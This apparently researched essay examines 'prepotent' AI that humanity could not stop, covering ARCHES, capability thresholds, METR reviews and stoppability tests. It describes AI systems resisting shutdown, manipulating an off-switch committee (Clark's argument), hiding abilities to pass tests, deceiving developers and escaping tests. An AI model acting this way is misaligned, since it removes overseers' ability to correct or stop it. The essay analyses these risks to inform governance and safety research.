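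By contrast, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts that AI systems that don't share human goals will seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with us, which would probably benefit both sides. This forecast assumes that no individual AI becomes strong enough to overthrow existing institutions by surprise. It is a reason to think prepotent AI might never arrive, but little reassurance if it does, because an AI that people can't stop has much less need of their courts and contracts.

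#### Conflicts between systems

Shah conceded that the outcome might be more like a random draw if several AI systems were in conflict. Two armies may both want to capture a city intact and still destroy it in the fighting. The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues give this some support, since agents serving different users often produced results that were bad for the whole group.

But results that nobody wants are not always random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After reading one added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

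The agents all made the same mistake because they responded to the warning in the same way. Choosing at random would have spread them more evenly. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. People would have no such alternative if thousands of similar systems all made the same mistake about the atmosphere.

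### Keeping the Earth habitable indefinitely

A prepotent AI would have to maintain the conditions for human life forever, while it transformed nearly everything else. Those conditions have held for as long as there have been humans, which may make the task seem easier than it is.

Critch and Krueger cite conflicting research on whether dangerous systems can be run safely. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect catastrophic failures in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. But studies of "high reliability organizations", such as nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, suggest that well-managed dangerous systems can run for decades without a serious accident.

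A prepotent AI that protected humanity for decades might still fail later. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a fatal mistake, humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving for 50 years but only a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000. When something goes wrong in air traffic control, controllers can ground the planes while they find the cause. Nobody could halt a prepotent AI in this way, so it would have to notice and correct its own mistakes.

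### Critch's case against ever building one

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he knows many people who want to build a powerful machine to control the Earth and protect humanity. They reason that humanity may destroy itself, so it should make something better than itself to take care of it. Critch thinks this makes sense logically but is very dangerous to attempt, because "if we aim and miss, we definitely, definitely die." He concludes that "we should never make prepotent AI."

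He does not think people are good at setting the knobs either, but they can correct their mistakes while they still control the knobs. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, supporters of the extinction doctrine likewise think that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible.

A team might also wrongly believe it had succeeded. ARCHES describes developers who know their AI is prepotent and intend it to do good, but overestimate how well they have aligned it, perhaps because the system deceives them. The risk grows with the number of teams. Critch imagines ten laboratories all working on a "safe world takeover" and worries that one will wrongly think it has solved the problem, which could kill people at the other nine however careful they are. If each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of making this mistake, there is a 40 percent chance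 that at least one will (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

#### When would the gamble be worth taking?

The case for a protector is stronger if humanity is in great danger without one. Suppose people face a 10 percent risk of extinction each century. A protector would remove that risk, but there is a 20 percent chance that it would kill everyone soon after deployment. Humanity's chance of surviving one century would be 90 percent without the protector and 80 percent with it. Over five centuries, the chance without it would fall to 59 percent, while the chance with it would still be 80 percent. Somebody who cared about the distant future could therefore accept a high risk that the protector would kill everyone.

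But people could also wait. If a century of research cut the protector's chance of failure to 5 percent, waiting would give them about an 86 percent chance of getting through that century and then deploying it safely (0.9 × 0.95). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a decision nobody can reverse is worth postponing if people expect to learn more.

This reasoning supports delaying an unstoppable protective AI better than it supports never building one. To rule it out permanently, Critch needs to show either that the risk of failure will always be too high or that people would lose too much even if the AI succeeded in protecting them. ARCHES is less strict than Critch was in the interview. It leaves open whether a research community deeply engaged in the problem could eventually hand over control of the Earth to AI and keep people alive. It also asks why anyone would take that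 risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that people can still stop.

Defenders of a protective AI could answer that an off switch is also a weakness, since a group that wanted to build a bioweapon might switch the protector off first. Critch proposes having many off switches instead. He argues that if disaster struck half of humanity, the other half would probably notice and act, provided it still could. This works better with many limited safety systems than with one powerful protector, because each system could have its own switch, and a saboteur who disabled one would still face the others.

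A forum commenter responding to Critch's position in 2020 defended prepotence differently, arguing that a prepotent AI might be harder to turn into a weapon. The commenter added that people would be less tempted to use it rashly because the consequences would so obviously be permanent. This could restrain developers who knew their AI was prepotent, but not those who failed to recognize it. ARCHES treats that failure as one of the main ways disaster could happen.

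### Safe but powerless

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Critch, suggested that prepotence might be incompatible with alignment. Critch thought this was possible, because people who reflected enough on the value of autonomy might conclude that an AI they couldn't stop was "fundamentally wrong" and would eventually alienate and destroy them. The moral judgment could be right even if such an AI never alienated or destroyed anyone.

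The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives an argument for this judgment. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies the idea to a superintelligence that governs people within set limits, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate them if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. *Digital Domination* (2025) likewise says that freedom requires more than going about life unimpeded.

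This objection is to unstoppable rulers, so it doesn't apply to all prepotent AI. An AI could be unstoppable without ruling anyone. Nobody can stop the Sun, but it doesn't dominate us, because it makes no decisions about how to treat us. A mass of factories that spread automatically might be much the same. People can also suffer domination without any prepotent AI, as they would under a dictator whose AI has a working off switch.

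Some people might be happy to have such a ruler. The forum commenter compared humans under a prepotent AI to contented housecats. But owners also decide whether their cats may go outside or have kittens. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could become "happy slaves" to a helpful AI that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. If the AI weren't prepotent, they could later take these choices back.

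Other writers have considered handing leadership to AI altogether. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects the temptation to let a more capable AI take over after humanity has done a poor job, calling it an abdication of responsibility. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses "AI successionists", who are open to digital species replacing humanity, and warns that an ideology urging people to let AI set their goals could soon gain support. Critch has met AI researchers who regard replacement by machines as inevitable and even as their field's job. Arguments for such a handover are a poor defense of a protective AI, because their supporters don't require the AI to protect anyone.

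#### Rulers that nobody can correct

Another objection to benevolent rulers is practical. The science fiction writer David Brin argues on his blog that societies found their mistakes faster once kings and lords could no longer escape criticism. Brin (2025) expects AI systems to evade criticism too, and cites an OpenAI model that tried to avoid shutdown. Even if a prepotent AI welcomed criticism, nobody could make it respond.

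Rost describes how the usual safeguards could fail. Democracies already give power to experts, such as central bankers, but legislatures can monitor them and take the power back, and courts and the public provide further checks. If a superintelligence governed, all these checks would depend on whether people could understand what it was doing. As with the conditions for survival, it matters a great deal whether the checks are independent. Five checks that each have a 50 percent chance of catching a serious error will together catch it 97 percent of the time if they are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they all succeed or fail together.

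Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of the problems, for example by limiting what the AI may decide. But people might never be able to understand the AI's reasons or contest its power on equal terms, and Rost concludes that these problems need new political theory.

### An off switch that nobody uses

Developers might try to avoid this by giving a protective AI an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still have a reason to keep anyone from using the switch. The AI would have no reason to destroy humanity, since that would defeat its goal. But if it was certain of its goal, it would see shutdown as a threat to human welfare, and it could reduce that threat by influencing the few people in charge of the switch.

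Suppose the AI wants to maximize the total welfare of 8 billion people, and a committee of 800 can switch it off. Even if manipulating the committee ruined all 800 lives, total welfare would fall by only one part in ten million. If the AI expected the risk of shutdown to reduce welfare by more than that, manipulation would seem worthwhile. To avoid this, under Clark's simplest assumptions, the share of people who hold the switch must be at least as large as the share of the goal that the AI would gain by controlling them. For a gain of 1 percent, 80 million people would need to hold the switch.

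The result would be a protector that people were formally free to stop but never did. This resembles the AI that breaks up every coalition against it. If people count as unable to stop an AI when the AI causes their failure to do so, this protector could become prepotent even if nobody removed its off switch. Clark compares the outcome to older stories, including E. M. Forster's tale of a machine that keeps people alive until they can't manage without it. Clark also mentions the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", which people would deliberately build and give surveillance and policing powers to protect humanity from itself.

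Clark's argument doesn't apply to every protector, because it assumes that the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, that manipulation harms only the committee, and that the AI sees no value in correction. An AI that thought it might be wrong about its goal would have a reason to accept shutdown, because the committee might know something it didn't. People disagree about how many real AI systems would be certain of their goals. Clark's argument is best read as a warning against building a protector that is sure it knows what is good for us.

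### Would a ban need an unstoppable enforcer?

The forum commenter also objected that a lasting ban on prepotent AI would be self-defeating, because a treaty that made it impossible to build prepotent AI anywhere on Earth would itself have to be an unstoppable power, which is what the ban was meant to prevent.

A ban that humans run and could repeal doesn't have this problem. If all of humanity wanted to end the ban, its inspectors, judges and soldiers would want that too, and they could stop enforcing it. The same is true of any institution made up entirely of people, however powerful.

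However, a ban that people can repeal may not last. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century. Laws against murder have lasted even though legislatures could repeal them, but those laws can survive thousands of violations, while a ban on prepotent AI might fail completely the first time somebody broke it. Still, Critch says that people should never build prepotent AI, which doesn't require making it impossible to build.

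#### Enforcement by AI

Governments might want AI to help enforce the ban. ARCHES proposes "existential safety systems", combinations of people and automated tools whose main purpose is to protect humanity. They might watch for factories that could easily build a destructive technology, predict conflicts, or help issue shutdown commands to other powerful machines. In most examples, the system warns human authorities, who then decide what to do. Critch and Krueger point out that such a system could be misused, so many countries would want a share of the control, and it might never exist if they couldn't agree.

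An enforcer like this isn't prepotent as long as people can switch it off, but they could lose that ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organization may keep the authority to shut down an AI but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. An enforcer that only inspected data centers would be fairly easy to give up, so it would be safer not to have it run hospitals and power grids as well.

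The overseers would also need to talk freely. ARCHES describes a committee member who suspects that an AI is misaligned but hesitates to propose shutting it down. If the proposal fails, the AI might find out and make a later shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend research on ways for committees to hold discussions that the AI can't observe or act on.

#### A ban that nobody can repeal

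The commenter's objection is strongest in the case of an AI enforcer that would keep the ban in force even if everyone wanted to end it. This enforcer would meet the unstoppability condition but might not meet the impact condition. If it only blocked dangerous projects, it would change the Earth far less than farming and industry have. Its impact would be enormous if preventing a transformation counted as causing one, but that is an unnatural reading of a definition about transforming the Earth.

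Even a permanent ban may therefore be possible without prepotent AI. But nobody could change the enforcer's rules, which is the defect Critch fears most in a protector. The rules would still apply if the enforcer mistook a hospital's computers for a forbidden project, or if people later found a safe way to build what it prohibited.

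## Rules meant to catch prepotence before deployment

A ban on prepotent AI could work only if someone could identify prepotent systems before deployment. For some systems that may be impossible, because prepotence depends partly on what happens after deployment, including the actions of people the developers have never met. Rules might still catch some of the mistakes that would lead to disaster.

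### Five ways to deploy unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger sort every possible deployment of unsurvivable AI into five types. They ask questions about its developers in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the type.

| Question | Type if the answer is yes | What prevention would take |
|---|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for the AI? | Uncoordinated development | Trusted assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
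| Did the team fail to see that the AI was, or would become, prepotent? | Unrecognized prepotence | A scientific theory for recognizing prepotence |
| Did the team fail to see that it was, or would become, unsurvivable? | Unrecognized misalignment | Reliable ways to align powerful AI and to notice when it isn't aligned |
| Did it happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment | Ways for developers to keep others from misusing what they build |
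| None of the above | Voluntary deployment | Ways to keep misguided people from developing powerful AI |

The machine economy is an example of uncoordinated development. Involuntary deployment includes accidents, which Critch and Krueger compare to a nuclear plant meltdown that someone is responsible for but nobody intended. It also includes theft by hackers or soldiers, and cases where an AI arranges its own release, as agents far short of prepotence did when they escaped their tests in 2026. People who don't care whether humanity survives could deploy a prepotent AI voluntarily, as could an armed group that hopes to threaten its enemies with an AI it can't control. Developers might also be persuaded to deploy one by confusing moral arguments, perhaps ones that an AI produced.

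A disaster with several causes counts only under the first type that fits. If thieves steal and run an AI whose developers never suspected that it was prepotent, the resulting disaster counts as unrecognized prepotence, even though better security would have prevented it. The classification is therefore a poor guide to how many disasters each safeguard would stop.

Testing an AI before deployment mainly helps a well-meaning team that is mistaken about what it has built. It does little to stop a team that knowingly deploys an unsurvivable AI, because that team already knows the danger. When teams develop AI without coordinating, none of them can test the combined system.

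### Prepotence that nobody recognizes

Developers may deploy an AI that is already prepotent because they never checked whether it was, or because they checked and got the answer wrong. If the AI becomes prepotent after deployment, they may have lost track of what it was doing, ignored reports about it, or read every report and still failed to predict the change.

Critch and Krueger think an AI that unexpectedly turns out to be prepotent is relatively likely to be unsurvivable, because its developers will have prepared for the wrong dangers. For example, a team that believes it has built a program for scheduling deliveries will prepare for late parcels, and those precautions won't stop the AI from making the atmosphere unbreathable.

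An AI's behavior can also hide what it is able to do, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose a team rejects every version of its AI that shows a dangerous ability, then trains another version and tests again. If each version is dangerous but has a 10 percent chance of passing the test, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). The team will then deploy a version whose dangerous abilities the test missed. An AI that can plan and reason about people might pass the test sooner, by learning that its developers hold back systems that seem too capable and hiding its abilities.

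Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low, starting from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its listed limitations include that this claim may be wrong, and that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested.

#### When the missing ability comes from someone else

In one case, Group A's AI becomes prepotent by learning from an algorithm that Group B published. Critch and Krueger classify this as uncoordinated development, but to Group A it would look just like unrecognized prepotence, because Group A did not expect its AI to become prepotent.

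The choice of label affects what a rule should require. If Group A is responsible, it should retest its AI whenever someone publishes a relevant algorithm, and it might also test the AI with the kinds of algorithms it expects others to publish. If neither group is responsible, someone has to monitor published research as a whole. Group B is badly placed to do this because Group A may have kept its AI secret.

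Critch and Krueger warn that without respected assessments of this kind, the world could accumulate "AI pollution" that eventually combines into something unsurvivable. Assessing algorithms would be harder than the comparison with pollution suggests. Scientists can add up tons of carbon dioxide because each has roughly the same effect, but an algorithm may have no effect until someone adds it to the one system that lacks it. Just 1,000 published algorithms would form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Nobody could test them all, so assessors would need a way to predict which combinations matter.

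### Which groups could build it?

Inspectors could instead start by identifying which research groups have the capacity to build prepotent AI. Research Direction 26 in Critch and Krueger's report concerns criteria for making this judgment. With good criteria, inspectors could pay attention to a group before it had built a system that would need to be tested or stopped.

Nuclear inspectors monitor highly enriched uranium and plutonium because a state can't make a nuclear weapon without one of them, and both are hard to produce and possible to measure. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, since the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized processors. But while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, an AI that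 takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> four years from now. Officials would have to keep lowering the computing threshold for inspection and inspecting more groups.

Criteria for individual groups would also miss the case of Groups A and B. Neither had the capacity to build prepotent AI alone, and they never worked together. Inspectors would have to ask what a group could build using everything others had published. By that standard, the list might become very long, and it would also be useful to spies.

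### The thresholds now in force

The European Union already uses computing power as a threshold. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

Regulators can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses and individuals use it. This criterion is closer to prepotence than a count of operations because it reflects how widely society uses the model. But the number of users is only a rough measure of dependence. A hundred million people might hardly miss a chatbot they use to write poems, while a program with fifty users could be impossible to give up if those users ran the power grid. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models also requires developers who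 sign it to assess the risk of loss of control.

Developers set their own thresholds, mostly for particular abilities. Anthropic has one for automating AI research and another for developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical abilities, hacking and self-improvement. An AI that can do AI research deserves special attention because it might develop whatever ability it lacks without a Group B to add it. Neither company's list covers dependence.

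#### Why ability thresholds are hard to apply

A threshold needs a test that can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had scored so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. One changed answer would move the survey's result by about 6 percentage points.

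Anthropic has since updated the threshold for AI research, but it is still hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. An early warning can still be useful if it comes somewhat late, but a late finding of prepotence would not be, because humanity could no longer stop the AI.

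Outsiders have trouble checking such judgments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is sensible in a race, and it could apply equally to evidence that an AI was about to become prepotent.

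### Low risk because the models can't do enough

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the other half of Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

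The review was a fairly light one, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a good reason not to worry much about it today, but the next model may be more capable, so safeguards are still needed. Limited ability is also more reassuring about some routes to prepotence than others. A model that can't do independent research won't outdo the world's scientists, but people can come to depend on a model no better than the one Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed.

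Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, which is close to the distinction behind prepotence. For models used inside the company, it claims that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm of both kinds if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. If a model were misaligned in all contexts and nobody knew, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm. This is also the case in which developers would be most surprised to find that they had deployed something they couldn't stop.

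In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the recent talk of auditing and verifying safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. This makes it hard for a regulator to write a rule more specific than a general requirement to be careful.

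The timing of tests may be easier to improve. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a risk assessment that covers a whole company and can be repeated periodically. METR considers this much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Repeated assessments also suit prepotence, since an AI can become prepotent years after its release. However, they would still not cover Group B, which is outside the company.

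### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more general limit on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty.

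Their reasoning is unusually close to the case against prepotent AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if people build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Critch made much the same objection to a protective AI.

#### Perplexity

To measure ability, Altman and Brockman favor perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

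loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity reflects better methods as well as bigger computers, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit simply by training more efficiently. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of *e*<sup>−500</sup>. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its loss per token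 is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. A limit of 10 would stop the first developer but not the second. Measuring loss per character instead would remove this difference, though developers would also have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of their training data.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and gained most of its advantage from the later stages of training. If the graph is accurate, a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and wants every leading developer to publish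 its scores.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take almost two years under a cap. Ivanov doubts they would follow it exactly, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

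#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's pretraining scores and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Ivanov's estimate suggests that the shift toward reinforcement learning would matter a good deal.

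A better measure of ability would help with Kaplan's main concern, which is self-improvement without human oversight. It would help less with prepotence, because even an exact score for everything a model can do doesn't measure how well people could manage without it.

Altman and Brockman partly account for this by setting their limits relative to people. If the limits can loosen as people become more capable, they should also tighten as people become weaker, but perplexity can't measure that weakening.

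### What a test of stoppability would measure

A direct test would compare times. Suppose everyone agrees to stop an AI. Let *D* be the time they need to shut it down everywhere and *W* the time before its effects can no longer be reversed. If being able to stop it includes surviving without it, two more times matter: *R*, the time people need to restore essential services without the AI, and *S*, how long they can live without those services. People can then stop the AI only if

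*D* < *W* and *R* < *S*.

Imagine an AI that organizes a country's food deliveries. In its first year, the old dispatchers could take over again in 5 days, and shops and warehouses hold 20 days of food. Ten years later, the dispatchers have retired, and replacing the AI would take 60 days. Because the AI is good at its job, the warehouses now hold only 6 days of food. The AI hasn't changed, but the country can no longer do without it, because the food would run out before the AI could be replaced.

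Some of these times can be measured. Inspectors could estimate *D* by finding out where an AI runs, who can reach the machines and how quickly an order to stop takes effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems. To test whether an AI could be stopped, somebody would have to extend the measure of intervention to the AI's customers and to anyone who had a copy.

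The obvious method for *R* is a drill. Hospitals already practice working without their computers, and a region could practice working without AI. Inspectors would need to simultaneously switch off all the AI systems that might replace one another, because people who can manage the loss of any one system may be helpless without all of them.

*W* is much harder to measure because it depends on what the AI would do if nobody stopped it, and inspectors cannot test that by letting it change the planet irreversibly. Tests on isolated networks can suggest how fast an AI might spread or build, but an AI that hid its abilities in other tests might hide them in these too, and might shut down promptly in every drill. Because estimates of *W* will be less reliable than estimates of *D* and *R*, inspectors should allow a wide margin.

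Drills would be expensive and unpopular, and a company whose product people had come to depend on would have strong reason to oppose them. They would also do some harm, because a region that depended heavily on AI would face a day or two of disruption. But the region could end the drill by switching the AI back on, and could then start training human dispatchers.
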